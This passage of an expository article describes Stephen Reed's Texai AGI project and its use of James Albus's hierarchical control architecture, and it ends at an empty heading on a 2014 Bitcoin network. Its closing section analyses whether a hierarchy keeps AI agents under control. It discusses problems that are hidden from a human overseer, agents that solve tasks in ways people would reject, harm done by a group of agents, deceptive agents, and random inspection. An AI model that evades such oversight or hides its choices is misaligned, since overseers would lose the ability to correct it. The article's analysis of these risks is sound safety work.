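# Stephen Reed's use of James Albus's hierarchical control system in Texai

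## Albus's control hierarchy

Texai was an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can learn and do the full range of intellectual tasks people can. The plan was to start with an English dialogue program that would acquire language skills and common sense and use them to improve its own performance. To organise the project's software agents, its founder, Stephen Reed, used James Albus's hierarchical control system from robotics. In this system, controllers are arranged in a tree, passing tasks down and reporting results and perceptions back up.

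That founder, Stephen Reed, had spent seven years at Cycorp, which makes Cyc, a hand-built base of commonsense knowledge. He had managed several projects there for DARPA, the US military's research agency.

James Albus (1935–2011) developed the control system. He was an engineer who left NASA in 1973 for the US standards bureau, later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He published a theory of the cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates fine movement, and then worked for three decades on controllers for robots, factories and vehicles. In *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (1991), Albus presented the hierarchy as a model of intelligence in general, covering insects and people as well as robots.

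### Inside one node

A node is one controller in the tree. Every node except the top one has a superior, and nodes usually have subordinates. Nodes at every level have the same four parts: sensory processing, a world model, value judgment and behavior generation.

Sensory processing groups the reports from below (raw sensor signals, at the bottom of the tree) into larger units, so that pixels become edges, edges become surfaces and surfaces become objects. The node's world model, its internal picture of the part of the world it controls, predicts the next readings. Sensory processing compares this prediction with what arrives, and the node uses any difference to correct the model. In *4D/RCS*, the NIST manual for unmanned military vehicles, Albus, Huang and colleagues (2002) suggest using Kalman filtering, a standard method of tracking something through noisy measurements, for this step.

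The world model holds current images and maps, a short list of the objects and events now under attention, and a long-term store of objects, rules and relationships. It also contains a simulator, so other parts of the node can send it both "What Is?" and "What If?" queries, as Albus called them.

Value judgment scores both the present situation and the simulated results of candidate plans on measures such as cost, risk and benefit. Albus and colleagues give an example of how these scores affect a vehicle's route. When contact with an enemy is likely, the vehicle's map assigns a high cost to roads and open ground and a lower cost to ground under tree cover. When contact is unlikely, roads have the lowest cost. The terrain and the planning program are the same in both cases, but the vehicle follows the tree line in the first and the road in the second.

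Behavior generation receives a task from the superior node and turns it into tasks for the subordinate nodes. It proposes a tentative plan, the world model simulates the result, and value judgment scores it. If the new plan scores higher than the stored one, it replaces it, and the loop repeats until the planning period ends. The node ends up with the highest-scoring plan it found, but the reliability of the scores is limited by the accuracy of its world model.

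Albus and colleagues regard general search over possible actions as too slow at levels where a node must replan more often than every few minutes, so the planner there typically picks from a library of recipes that people or programs prepared beforehand. If a node lacks a recipe for a command, or the resources that the recipe requires, it returns an error message to its superior. Albus thought that success at complex tasks usually depends more on how much of this knowledge is stored than on clever planning. The hierarchy provides a place to store the knowledge, but someone still has to supply it or the system has to learn it.

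While the planner prepares the next plan, a separate component, the executor, carries out the current one. For a single motor, Albus and colleagues write its rule as

command = planned action + k × (goal state − predicted state)

where k is a gain that sets how strongly the controller corrects an error. When prediction and goal agree, only the planned action remains. When a step fails outright, the executor switches within one control cycle to an emergency action from its store, and the planner starts on a replacement.

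### How nodes form a tree

Each node issues tasks to its subordinates as commands, which they break into smaller tasks, until the commands at the lowest level specify the force or position of a single motor. Status reports travel back up the same chain. Each node takes commands from only one superior at a time.

The tree can change shape, however. Albus started from a lattice, a layered network in which a node can link to several superiors and current priorities determine which link is active. In his example, the mouth belongs to the manipulation subsystem during eating and to the communication subsystem during speech. Albus and colleagues give a military example, in which control of a wing of unmanned aircraft passes from a base controller at take-off to a route controller in flight and a combat controller during an attack.

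The chain of command is a tree, but any node may send queries, requests or broadcasts to any other, so the exchange of information forms a graph that could in principle connect every node to every other. Albus estimated that the sideways traffic within one branch may exceed the traffic along the chain of command by orders of magnitude.

Albus and colleagues let the designer choose how much discretion a subordinate has. If the component that assigns jobs within a node also does most of the scheduling, the result is micro-management. If it keeps only general oversight, the subordinate agents negotiate jobs and resources among themselves, as in a market. An operator interface lets people insert commands, change priorities or halt the system at any level, and a person can take the place of a node. Each vehicle carries surrogate copies of the nodes above it in case radio contact fails. The surrogates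 estimate what those nodes would have commanded.

### The tenfold rule

Albus writes in *The NIST Real-time Control System (RCS) An Applications Survey* that the levels differ mainly in the bandwidth of their control loops. Bandwidth is roughly how fast a loop can respond to change. Under his 1991 rule, control bandwidth falls by about a factor of ten at each higher level, and planning horizons grow by about the same factor. Maps and memories also cover more space and time at each higher level, in correspondingly less detail.

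Albus called this a theorem, but he used the word for statements he felt could be shown to be true, and he did not prove this one. He based the bandwidth claim on control theory, where nested loops tend to become unstable unless their speeds differ by about a factor of ten. Intuitively, if a superior sends new corrections before its subordinate has finished responding to the last ones, it will correct the same error twice.

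The main reason to give higher levels longer planning horizons is to limit search. The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. With three options at each step, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-step plans and about 3.5 billion twenty-step plans. Albus therefore proposed limiting each planner, for example to ten steps ahead and ten subsystems to coordinate, and leaving longer stretches of time to the level above, which plans in coarser steps. Three levels of ten-step plans span a thousand of the smallest steps, though no planner looks more than ten of its own steps ahead.

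Suppose, then, that the bottom level replans every 50 milliseconds. Multiplying by ten gives 0.5, 5, 50 and 500 seconds for the next four levels. Albus and colleagues suggest the following values for a force of unmanned vehicles:

| Level | What it coordinates | Planning horizon | Replanning interval | Reaction latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servo | single motors | 50 ms | 50 ms | 5 ms |
| Primitive | groups of motors | 500 ms | 50 ms | 50 ms |
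| Subsystem | one subsystem, such as mobility | 5 s | 500 ms | 200 ms |
| Vehicle | one whole vehicle | 50 s | 5 s | 500 ms |
| Section | several vehicles | 10 min | 50 s | 2 s |
| Platoon | 10 or more vehicles | 1 h | 5 min | 5 s |
| Company | 40 or more vehicles | 5 h | 30 min | 10 s |
| Battalion | 160 or more vehicles | 24 h | 2 h | 20 s |

The series from 50 milliseconds to 500 seconds appears here nearly intact, but as planning horizons. Each level's replanning interval is about the same as the planning horizon of the level below, because a node should replan after about a tenth of its horizon. For example, a Subsystem node plans five seconds ahead and makes a new plan every half second.

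Higher up, from Section to Battalion, the horizons grow by a factor of only about five or six per level. A strict tenfold rule would have given the battalion a horizon of 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days, instead of the one day listed in the table.

Reaction latency fits the rule worst. It rises tenfold from Servo to Primitive, then only two- to fourfold per level, even though it is the column closest to bandwidth, where the stability argument applies. Latency is a minimum delay, and a designer can run a loop more slowly, so the table does not contradict Albus outright. But it suggests that the NIST engineers treated ten as a rule of thumb. Albus and colleagues expect other numbers for other kinds of system, and their figures vary even within the report. Elsewhere in it, the Servo level replans every 5 milliseconds and the Vehicle level plans a minute ahead.

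### One task, down the levels and back

For example, a vehicle driving to a point might find a boulder in its way. The boulder is invented, but the command names, maps and timings are the ones Albus and colleagues give for a vehicle moving at about 10 metres per second.

The Section node, which coordinates several vehicles, sends one of them the command NavigateToGoalPoint with a pair of coordinates and an arrival time. The Vehicle node plans on a map that extends 500 metres, or 50 seconds of driving, and is divided into 4-metre squares. It chooses a route that takes account of roads, gullies and tree lines, then divides it into about ten legs of five seconds each. It sends the first leg to the mobility subsystem as the command GoWithinCorridorTo, which specifies a position, speed, heading and a boundary on each side. A boulder one metre wide, 30 metres ahead, is smaller than one square on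 this map.

The Subsystem node's map reaches only 50 metres, but its squares are 40 centimetres wide, so the boulder is two or three squares across. The node bends the path around the boulder, keeping it inside the corridor, and issues GoTo commands about half a second apart. The Primitive node turns these into speed and steering settings that account for the vehicle's mass and its risk of rolling over. The Servo node converts the settings into commands for individual motors every 5 milliseconds. It has no map or representation of a boulder and works only to reach a given wheel angle.

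As feedback moves up the hierarchy, sensors on the wheels and steering measure what the motors actually did, and the Servo node corrects small errors immediately. The node that points the cameras can share its information about the boulder with the steering node at the same level. The mobility subsystem sends the Vehicle node a status message with the position, speed and heading it predicts for the end of the leg, and an estimated time of arrival. If the detour adds half a second, the Vehicle node can make up the time on a later leg without a change to the Section node's plan.

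Now suppose the boulder is the edge of a rockfall that blocks the whole corridor. The mobility subsystem finds no path that satisfies its command and reports failure. The Vehicle node then looks for another corridor. The problem reaches the Section node only if no route works, and that node can change the deadline or give the job to another vehicle. An error rises only to the first level that can handle it, so a person watching from the top would never learn of most errors without asking.

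### RCS, the Reference Model Architecture and 4D/RCS

The literature uses three easily confused names for this design. RCS, the Real-time Control System, refers to the whole NIST family of hierarchical controllers and a library of free software. It began with a controller that Anthony Barbera built for laboratory robots in the mid-1970s, and NIST later adapted it for factories, undersea vehicles and space robots. The early versions lacked two parts of the node described above. The third generation added the world model, and the fourth, in the 1990s, added explicit value judgment.

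Albus derived the Reference Model Architecture, a general design for intelligent systems, from RCS, and Reed used this name most often. The architecture specifies a system's parts and how they connect, but leaves the choice of algorithms open. Kaminka, in university lecture notes on robot control, similarly describes RCS as a "framework, not a system".

4D/RCS is the version for unmanned ground vehicles. Albus set out the first draft in *4-D/RCS* (1997) for Demo III, a US Army programme of experimental vehicles. The 2002 report extended the design to whole units of manned and unmanned vehicles. Albus explains in *4-D/RCS Reference Model Architecture for Unmanned Ground Vehicles* that "4-D" stands for three dimensions plus time. The term comes from a German project on machine vision for vehicles.

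Even specialists mixed the names up. In *Behavior Generation in Intelligent Systems*, Albus and Meystel (1997) called "RCS" partly misleading because a large literature deals with all kinds of real-time controllers, and noted that most speakers at a recent meeting had referred to NIST's results as NASREM, the variant for space-station robots. Keeping the names distinct matters when weighing evidence, because a vehicle that drives well under 4D/RCS is evidence for one set of algorithms within the framework, but much weaker evidence for the framework itself.

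### The contrast with subsumption

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, took nearly the opposite approach to Albus in his subsumption architecture of 1986, which stacks simple behaviours with little or no world model. The lowest layer might avoid objects, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might explore. All the layers read the sensors and run in parallel, and a higher layer takes effect by blocking or replacing the signals of a lower one, so no top node assigns goals. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps sensing it cannot act on an out-of-date map. This is a fair criticism of Albus's design, in which the world may change between sensing and action, and frequent replanning reduces the problem without removing it. Albus and colleagues reply that purely reactive machines cannot combine evidence over time or draw on prior knowledge. They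 overstate the case a little, since Brooks built his layers from small state machines that hold some data, but such a robot cannot plan a route to a place its sensors cannot reach. Kaminka points out that both designs couple sensing and acting at every level, and that RCS differs in its explicit models, planning and strict chain of command. Subsumption also lacks symbols and any large memory, which makes it a poor basis for understanding language. That would have been a serious handicap for Texai, which was meant to begin with conversation in English.

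## Reed's case and the plan for Texai

Reed discovered Albus's work in 2002, four years before he left Cycorp and began building what became Texai. His case for using Albus's system is scattered across a mailing-list post, a discussion thread and half a page of a conference paper.

### The 2002 post

Reed (2002) recommended the Reference Model Architecture in *Albus / NIST / RMA*, a post of 29 June to the SL4 mailing list on advanced machine intelligence. He said he learned of it through a tip from "Ben". Reed gave no surname, but this was probably Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher whose Novamente system he later compared with Texai. Reed had bought or borrowed three books: *Engineering of Mind* (2001) and *Intelligent Systems* (2002), both by Albus and Alexander Meystel, and *The RCS Handbook* (2001), by Veysel Gazi and others. He called the first an introduction and the second a textbook.

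Reed summarised the node as a feedback loop running from sensors to actuators. In his version, value judgment rates what the node perceives and reinforces the associated behaviour. He left out the simulation of candidate plans, which is central to Albus's account. The summary was very brief, so the omission may mean little, but his description suggests that he saw the node as something that could learn.

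He described the nodes, which the NIST software calls modules, as a lattice that "becomes a tree to achieve a particular high level goal".

NIST offered its RCS software for download, but Reed thought it was mostly infrastructure for passing messages between programs. It lacked the planner and other reasoning components that he considered important for Cyc. He therefore wanted Cycorp to re-implement the design in its own system, with Cyc's reasoning and knowledge representation in place of NIST's. Albus's nodes need a large store of knowledge, which Cyc had, and Reed hoped the architecture would give Cyc "additional intelligent behaviors".

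Reed was preparing an internal presentation to pitch this, and warned that success was "not assured" because the architecture was so different from what Cyc did. It is not known whether Cycorp adopted any of it.

Reed wrote at the end of the post that if the rest of the world did nothing, AGI "may well come out of NIST". He based this forecast on how impressed he was by the textbook's ambition and the amount of background that Albus and Meystel supplied. He cited no experiment in which a hierarchy had done anything close to general reasoning.

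### Why choose a hierarchy?

In 2002, Reed praised the design more than he argued for it. A fuller case has to draw on the general reasons for hierarchical control, and the text below infers how they apply to Texai.

A hierarchy divides up decisions, so no single controller has to manage the whole task. This would be a practical advantage for a project that hoped to recruit many volunteers as teachers, because a person who knew about invoices could teach an agent to handle them without understanding the rest of the system.

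Higher controllers also plan over longer periods, so they have time for slow methods. Logical inference over a large knowledge base may take far too long to help steer a vehicle, but a controller that replans every half hour can spend a minute on inference. The upper levels are therefore a natural place for the kind of reasoning Cyc does.

Superiors set goals for the layers below and generally don't override their local decisions, so an agent that has learned a job can keep doing it in its own way when the plans above it change.

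Lastly, reactive and symbolic methods can share one system. The lowest levels can be finite-state machines, simple programs that switch between a fixed set of states as signals arrive. They can also be a subsumption architecture of the kind Brooks proposed, which has no mathematical model of the world. Higher levels use planners and symbolic models, because there the system must act on events that it expects but cannot yet sense.

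Texai made no use of this last advantage in its early years. In April 2008 Reed (2008) told the AGI mailing list that his current approach was "symbolic-only". He took comfort from a paper on the psychology of concepts and quoted its statement that the brain is undoubtedly a symbolic system. The paper supported his approach less than he suggested, because the same passage describes growing scepticism that the brain thinks in "discrete amodal symbols", meaning symbols with no tie to sight, hearing or any other sense. The terms in a Cyc-style knowledge base are symbols of this kind.

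### The 2007 roadmap

In December 2007 Jim Lewis, a member of an online AGI discussion group, told Reed that he had spent several minutes on the Texai website without learning the project's general approach. Reed (2007), in *Roadmap for the Texai project*, replied that he had posted a roadmap. His summary in that thread is the only source for its contents. The roadmap started with the English dialogue system, continued with an "Albus (hierarchical control) Network", and led eventually to the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence is supposed to surpass human intelligence.

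The dialogue system came first because it would let people "mentor Albus Nodes via English conversation". Albus's planners rely on recipes, and under Reed's plan anyone who could explain a job in English would be able to supply one.

Reed's experience at Cycorp made him confident that he could build such a system. He had been the company's first manager on Rapid Knowledge Formation, a DARPA project. Cycorp had originally proposed that experts in a subject would extend Cyc's knowledge by conversing with it. According to Reed, Cycorp instead delivered a system much more narrowly tailored to the subjects DARPA chose for the evaluation, and never really used it elsewhere. He believed he could build the original design with a few improvements.

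One improvement was a reversible grammar, which uses the same rules to understand and produce sentences. Cyc used separate code for each task, so it could not understand everything it could say. Reed had also watched Cycorp's developers spend most of their time maintaining old code. That code included a collection of parsers (programs that work out the structure of a sentence), some of which were very slow on sentences of more than 15 words. He wanted a small program that could be taught the rest of its language.

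Reed also required the system to turn each utterance into precise logical statements, keep track of the topic and remember what the user had told it. It would acquire knowledge as the earlier Cycorp systems had, and it would acquire skills "beyond the current state-of-the-art". A control hierarchy needs skill acquisition most, since its nodes have to carry out tasks as well as store facts. This was also the only requirement for which Reed could not point to an earlier system.

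Lewis found such broad approaches "overly ambitious" and preferred demonstrable progress on components of AGI, as in the work of Eric Baum and Robert Hecht-Nielsen. He suggested that Reed would get more useful comments by describing one component in more detail. Reed responded with the account of the dialogue system above, but he didn't defend the later stages. He had already conceded that it was a "disputed hypothesis" whether symbolic logic and old-fashioned AI would work. He thought a compelling dialogue system would make the rest of the roadmap, including the hierarchy, more plausible.

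Lewis's second objection was to Cyc itself. He thought that building a large knowledge base by hand was the opposite of the right approach, which was to program the *acquisition* of knowledge. Reed shared that aim and wanted software that could learn from a wider group than "programmers, logicians and philosophers". But he expected to write some more knowledge by hand first, mainly about the situations and events that verbs describe and who or what takes part in them. He hypothesised that, with a sufficiently expressive starting vocabulary, the system could learn the remaining words through dialogue.

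Both men wanted a system that learns, but they disagreed about how much someone must build by hand before the system can learn the rest through conversation. Cyc's developers had been entering knowledge by hand since the 1980s without reaching that point. Reed was betting that a system would need much less work by hand if its first subject was the English language. An experiment could settle this, but in 2007 he did not yet have the program to run it on.

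Two months later another member asked Reed, who was writing Texai in Java, whether he had considered mixing it with Scala, another programming language. Reed's stated reasons for using Java were mostly practical, such as his own experience and the number of available libraries, but he also expected Java to scale to "message-driven, Internet-sized computing". In the long run he wanted Texai to program itself, eventually in machine code with no human-readable source. He guessed that this would make Texai about ten times faster. The change would also make conversation more important, because people could no longer check an agent by reading its program.

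### Agents, agencies and human roles

Reed's *Bootstrap Dialog* (2009), a paper for the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, described how the finished system would be organised. Reed began from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to build a machine that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. Texai would consist of a "vastly distributed set of skilled agents", grouped into agencies, each with its own mission. The agents would form "a hierarchical control structure, as described by James Albus". For the details Reed cited *Intelligent Systems*, the textbook he had recommended on SL4 seven years earlier.

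Users would either converse with a shared copy of Texai on a remote computer or download their own, which would run faster. Each copy would host one or more agents and connect to the others in a cloud. An agent would keep the knowledge it was currently using close at hand, with encrypted duplicates elsewhere in the cloud. Reed hoped to need very little central infrastructure, perhaps a few rented servers at $30 a month each to connect users' computers to one another. The hierarchy determines whose tasks an agent carries out, wherever in the cloud it runs, so two agents on one laptop could be in distant parts of the hierarchy.

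Such a system would need many mentors. Reed proposed to find them in existing organisations, where each person would have one or more Texai agents as proxies for their roles. He hoped that organisations would embrace Texai and that a "multitude of volunteers" would then teach the agents. Albus's battalion was already organised like a human institution, but the most original part of Reed's plan was to attach his hierarchy to real organisations and use their members as its teachers.

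Reed contrasted the approach with Novamente, Goertzel's AGI system. Goertzel also planned to raise an artificial child, but Novamente would learn from more than English dialogue. The contrast concerns teaching, and Reed did not argue in the paper that an Albus hierarchy would organise a mind better than Goertzel's design.

He also left most of the hierarchy unspecified, including the number of levels, the planning horizons and the format for commands. He called the design the Reference Model Architecture in 2002, an "Albus Network" in 2007 and a "hierarchical control structure" in 2009. He did not mention 4D/RCS in any of the three places, so there is little reason to think he meant to carry over the timings and map sizes that NIST chose for military vehicles.

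### An illustration: a furniture workshop

The following example is invented. It combines Reed's idea of role proxies with Albus's rules for passing tasks and reports.

Three people run a furniture workshop, and each of their roles has a Texai agent. Maria manages the workshop and deals with customers, so she has a management agent and a sales agent. Tom buys materials and keeps the books, so he has a purchasing agent and a bookkeeping agent. Lena makes the furniture and has a production agent.

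A school orders 20 oak tables for 1 September, and Maria tells her management agent to have them delivered on time. The five agents now form an agency whose mission is to fill this order, with the management agent at the top. It commands the purchasing agent to obtain the oak by 5 August for no more than €3,000, and the production agent to have the tables finished by 28 August.

The purchasing agent requests prices from four suppliers. Only one is within the budget, and it cannot deliver until 9 August. The purchasing agent sends a query sideways to the production agent, which works out that Lena can still finish by the 28th if she repairs some chairs first and starts the tables on the 9th. The purchasing agent cannot change its own deadline, so it reports the problem and the new schedule up to the management agent, which moves the deadline to 9 August. If no supplier had been within the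 budget, the management agent would have had to ask Maria whether to spend more or refuse the order.

When the oak arrives, Tom finds that the supplier has added a delivery charge that the purchasing agent left out of its comparison. He tells the agent, in English, to always include delivery charges. The agent stores the rule and applies it to the next order. On 28 August the production agent reports that the tables are finished, the bookkeeping agent reports the final cost, and the management agent passes both reports to Maria.

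In January the workshop has to prepare its annual accounts. For this goal, Reed's lattice forms a different tree, in which the bookkeeping agent is at the top and sends tasks to the sales and purchasing agents.

Tom's purchasing agent takes commands from the management agent, but it stands in for Tom and learns from him. Suppose Tom distrusts the cheap supplier and tells his agent never to use it, while the management agent requires the lowest price. Under Albus's rule, a node takes commands from only one superior at a time, though a person may take a node's place. Reed did not explain whether a mentor such as Tom counts as a teacher, a superior or both.

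### What Reed had built

By April 2007 Reed had a large store of knowledge about English words but no dialogue system. He had combined OpenCyc, the free version of Cyc's knowledge base, with three dictionaries: WordNet, Wiktionary and a pronouncing dictionary from Carnegie Mellon University. His program slowed down as the store grew past 20 million statements. In tests, another database ran very fast with fewer than 100,000 statements, so he set out to split his 27 million rows into about 300 pieces of roughly 90,000 rows each. A network of peers would hold the pieces and exchange messages, though for the time being he planned to run all the peers inside one program on his own computer. This was the part of the code closest to a distributed system, but the peers were meant to divide up a database and did not command one another.

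By the time of the 2009 paper, Reed had a merged lexicon of 10.4 million statements, divided into parts that each fitted into two gigabytes of memory. It covered words much better than meanings. WordNet groups words into about 113,000 sets of synonyms, and Reed had links from about 12,000 of these to concepts in OpenCyc. For the other 89 per cent or so, Texai had a dictionary definition in English but no matching concept to reason with. Reed planned to fill the gaps through conversations with mentors.

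He also had a parser, which he demonstrated on the sentence "the book is on the table". It reads one word at a time from left to right and never goes back. The sentence is ambiguous, because "book" can mean a book of matches and something "on the table" can be open to negotiation. The parser therefore keeps several interpretations, for example the best four, and scores them by how well they fit the information already in the system. If the conversation has mentioned a room, the system follows links outwards from "room" and "table" until they meet at "furniture". This connection favours the physical table, since rooms contain furniture and a table is a piece of furniture.

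The same rules produced sentences, but Reed described the component that planned what to say as "rudimentary". It chose among wordings by simple preferences, such as using fewer words or words that the listener probably knew. The system then checked that it could understand its own sentence by parsing it, given the conversation so far and the user's presumed beliefs.

The dialogue system resembles part of an Albus node, though Reed did not make the comparison here. The parser processes incoming signals, the record of the conversation and of the user's beliefs is a small world model, and checking a sentence before uttering it is a little like simulating a plan before carrying it out. But the program had no higher node to take tasks from and no lower nodes to send them to. Reed was also postponing any link between most of its concepts and physical perception, so at first it would have direct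 experience only of English utterances and the people who typed them.

No one had yet taught the system the way the roadmap required, either. In the paper, Reed left the hypothesis "that bootstrapping works" to be tested in future experiments. He illustrated it with an imagined conversation in which a user explains that a book "on neuroscience" is about neuroscience, not lying on top of it. Mentoring the Albus nodes was to come after this stage, so in 2009 the hierarchy was still at least one major stage away.

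Later descriptions of the project don't show even two Texai agents working as superior and subordinate. The undated project page on OSDN, a site that hosts open-source software, covers the Java code and the partitioned knowledge base but doesn't mention agents or a hierarchy. In a 2012 speaker biography on the events site Sched, the dialogue system is still to be built first, and hierarchical control systems appear only in a list of Reed's interests. The closest later design is in *Bitcoin Cooperative Proof-of-Stake*, where Reed (2014) proposed running Bitcoin on a "hierarchical network" of software agents.

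## Whether a hierarchy gives scale and control

A hierarchy might help Texai by letting a very large number of agents work together without overwhelming any of them, and by keeping those agents doing what people want. The two claims need separate tests, because a hierarchy could scale to a million agents and still pass a bad order to all of them.

### The arithmetic of a large tree

A hierarchy leaves the higher levels time for slow reasoning and also limits how many others each agent has to manage. Reed never said how large Texai's tree would be, but suppose it had six levels below the top and each agent above the bottom level had ten subordinates. The bottom level would then have 10⁶ = 1,000,000 agents, and the whole tree would have 1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000 = 1,111,111. No agent would directly manage more than ten others, whereas direct coordination among all the bottom agents would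 involve about 500 billion pairs.

But problems also travel up the tree. Suppose each bottom agent meets one problem a day that it can't solve, and each level above solves 90 per cent of the problems it receives and passes on the rest. A node just above the bottom receives ten problems and passes one up. Its superior has ten such subordinates, so it also receives ten, as does every node up to the top. If each level solves only half, the load on a node grows fivefold with every level, and the top node receives 31,250 problems a day.

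The hierarchy therefore scales only if agents can solve most problems close to where they arise, which depends as much on the kind of work as on the hierarchy. A motor controller can correct a small steering error alone, but a late delivery in an office may affect purchasing, production and sales at once. Albus expected far more messages to pass sideways than along the chain of command, and the limit of ten subordinates does not reduce the number of sideways messages.

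A tree is also vulnerable near the top. Losing one node just below the top cuts off 100,000 bottom agents. Most nodes matter much less, since 90 per cent of them are at the bottom, and the failure of a randomly chosen node disables or cuts off only about six bottom agents on average. Backing up the few important nodes would therefore add few nodes to the system. If a node and its backup are each down 1 per cent of the time and fail independently, both are down 0.01 per cent of the time. Two copies of the same program are likely to share bugs, though, so the real figure would be higher.

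Errors in commands may be harder to fix than failed nodes. An order from the top passes through six handovers before it reaches a bottom agent. If each handover keeps the goal intact with probability 0.99, and errors are independent, the goal reaches the agent intact with probability 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.94. At 0.9 per handover, that probability falls to 0.53, so on average about 470,000 of the million bottom agents would be working towards the wrong goal. A flatter tree with 100 subordinates per node needs only three handovers to reach a million bottom agents, which raises the probability to 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, but each node then has to coordinate 100 others.

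Checking each command would help more. If a subordinate restates its orders and its superior corrects nine errors in ten, the probability that a handover is correct rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Reed's reversible grammar would have suited this, because Texai was supposed to understand everything it could say. However, he did not propose using it for commands between nodes. This method catches only misunderstandings that show up in the restatement. If Maria's agent orders "good oak" and the purchasing agent replies that it will buy good oak, they may still mean different things by "good".

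### Evidence from vehicles, a simulated animal and teams of agents

In 2001 the Demo III vehicles, which used Albus's design, drove across miles of difficult off-road terrain while avoiding rocks and trees. The system also coordinated the movements of groups of vehicles in response to high-level goals. NIST studied the same approach in manufacturing, transport and robot cranes. Few AGI proposals at the time had a comparable engineering record.

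This record shows that engineers can build a working tree of controllers when they know the machine's parts and its physics. One 4D/RCS planner, for example, chooses from a list of drivable trajectories that engineers computed in advance for a fixed set of speeds and steering angles. Nobody can prepare a comparable list for a task like "find a reliable supplier". The trees were also small, and the battalion of 160 or more vehicles was a notional design. A successful demonstration also doesn't show that another architecture would have done worse on the same terrain.

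Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* did compare two architectures directly, on a much smaller problem. She used a simulated world that Toby Tyrrell built to study how an agent chooses its next action. In it, a small male animal has to find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep clean, sleep in its den and mate. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its life.

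Tyrrell's own controller, ERP, evaluates all the animal's needs in parallel. It passes weighted recommendations from each need down a network and chooses only at the bottom, where it can pick an action that serves several needs at once. Bryson's controller, Edmund, picks the most urgent need that currently applies and follows a single branch of actions for it, ignoring information that only the other branches would use. It rechecks the list of needs after every small action, so the animal can still break off courtship if a predator appears.

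Tyrrell had designed a standard world and three variants, and Bryson added versions of all four in which food was scarce. The table gives the average number of matings per life.

| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Worse navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
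| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

Edmund beat ERP in three of the four worlds with either food supply. With normal food, Edmund averaged 8.5 over the four worlds and ERP averaged 8.3, and Bryson reports that the overall lead was not statistically significant. With scarce food, Edmund averaged 8.3 and ERP 6.1. Edmund was also much simpler, with 26 numerical thresholds to set, compared with ERP's 264 weights.

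Some of Edmund's lead probably comes from tuning. Bryson tried random settings of six thresholds in 4,400 trials and retested the best few, which raised the animal's average score by 25 per cent. She ran ERP as Tyrrell had left it, and she acknowledges that coming second and having a target to beat is an advantage.

Her result supports one argument for hierarchy, that a controller is easier to design if it commits to one branch and ignores the rest. But ERP is a hierarchy too, so the experiment compares a system that decides at every level with one that decides only at the bottom. Edmund also differs from Albus's design in a way that may matter. After an error, it returns to the top and chooses again instead of passing the error up a chain of superiors. That is easy inside one program controlling one animal, but a tree of a million agents on different computers would have to consult the top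 node constantly, which the tree is supposed to avoid.

Teams of language-model agents are closer to what Reed had in mind, since they can take orders and report back in English. Developers often put a manager agent in charge of specialists, and such teams have done better than a single model with a basic prompt. That comparison doesn't show whether the chain of command helped, because a team also gets more computation and more chances to correct its work. A fairer test would give the same models, tools and computing budget to a managed team and a team of equals, and would include both tasks that divide neatly and tasks that don't, since Texai would face both. Because a team with one manager has a single level of handovers, the results would still be weak evidence about a tree with six.

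### Would the hierarchy keep Texai under control?

Reed is not known to have argued that the hierarchy would make AGI safe or controllable. He did not make the argument in his 2002 post recommending Albus's design, in what he wrote about the roadmap in 2007, or in his 2009 paper. He may have made it on his blog or in the roadmap itself. The argument below is reconstructed from the parts of his plan, and he might not have endorsed it.

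Each agent in the tree has a limited task. The purchasing agent in a furniture workshop, for example, has a budget and a deadline, and can do its job without planning for anything beyond them. Its superior sets its goals, so it needs no long-term aims of its own. A mentor who knows the job can notice its mistakes and correct them in English.

Eric Drexler made a related case in *The Open Agency Model*. If different systems have separate roles and bounded tasks, people have more places to inspect the work and intervene. Drexler contrasts this approach with the common picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent whose goals and plans are internal and perhaps secret, and which may deceive people. An Albus hierarchy has separate roles, and its commands and status reports are messages that people could read.

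But if every agent takes its goals from above, everything seems to depend on the goals and value judgments at the top. Suppose the workshop's management agent cares only about output. It could tell one agent to speed up the saws, another to cut spending on maintenance and a third to shorten Lena's breaks. Each instruction might look reasonable to the agent that receives it, and only the management agent would know how the instructions fit together. The limits on the subordinates' tasks would make them less likely to notice the danger to Lena, rather than protect her from it.

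The same problem can arise without a bad leader. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), a paper from Google, points out that agents below the level of AGI can form a group agent, much as people form corporations, and that the group can do things none of its members could do alone. Testing each agent by itself could therefore miss harm done by the tree as a whole.

One reply is that the top of a hierarchy isn't necessarily its most powerful part. A chess club can be an agent with its own goals and budget, and its members are agents within it. The club is at a higher level, yet many members may have far more money and influence than it does. On this view, one agent can contain another without having power over it.

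The reply is correct about clubs, but it applies only partly to Texai. A club consists of its members, whereas the top node in Albus's design is a separate controller that issues orders to the others. Texai's top node might still have been weak in practice, because many agents would have run on computers belonging to users, who could presumably switch them off. Reed did not say whether an agent or its owner could refuse a command. If the top node were too weak to impose bad goals on its subordinates, it also couldn't reliably impose good ones.

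The objection also leaves out the value judgments made lower in the hierarchy. Good goals at the top are necessary but not enough, because every node in Albus's design scores its own candidate plans. If the purchasing agent's scores reflect only price, it can carry out a sensible order by choosing a supplier that Maria would never accept.

Mentors are the best protection against this kind of error, because Tom knows the suppliers and may notice a strange choice if he looks. In the tree of a million agents, when each level solves 90 per cent of its problems, only ten problems a day reach the top. This lets the tree scale by keeping the top node's job manageable, but it also makes the tree harder to supervise, because a person stationed at the top never hears about the other 999,990 problems, including any that an agent "solved" in a way people would reject.

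Random inspections would recover some of the lost information. If one agent in a thousand is misbehaving, a random sample of 3,000 agents has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one misbehaving agent, since 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. The inspector would still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

### The 2014 Bitcoin network

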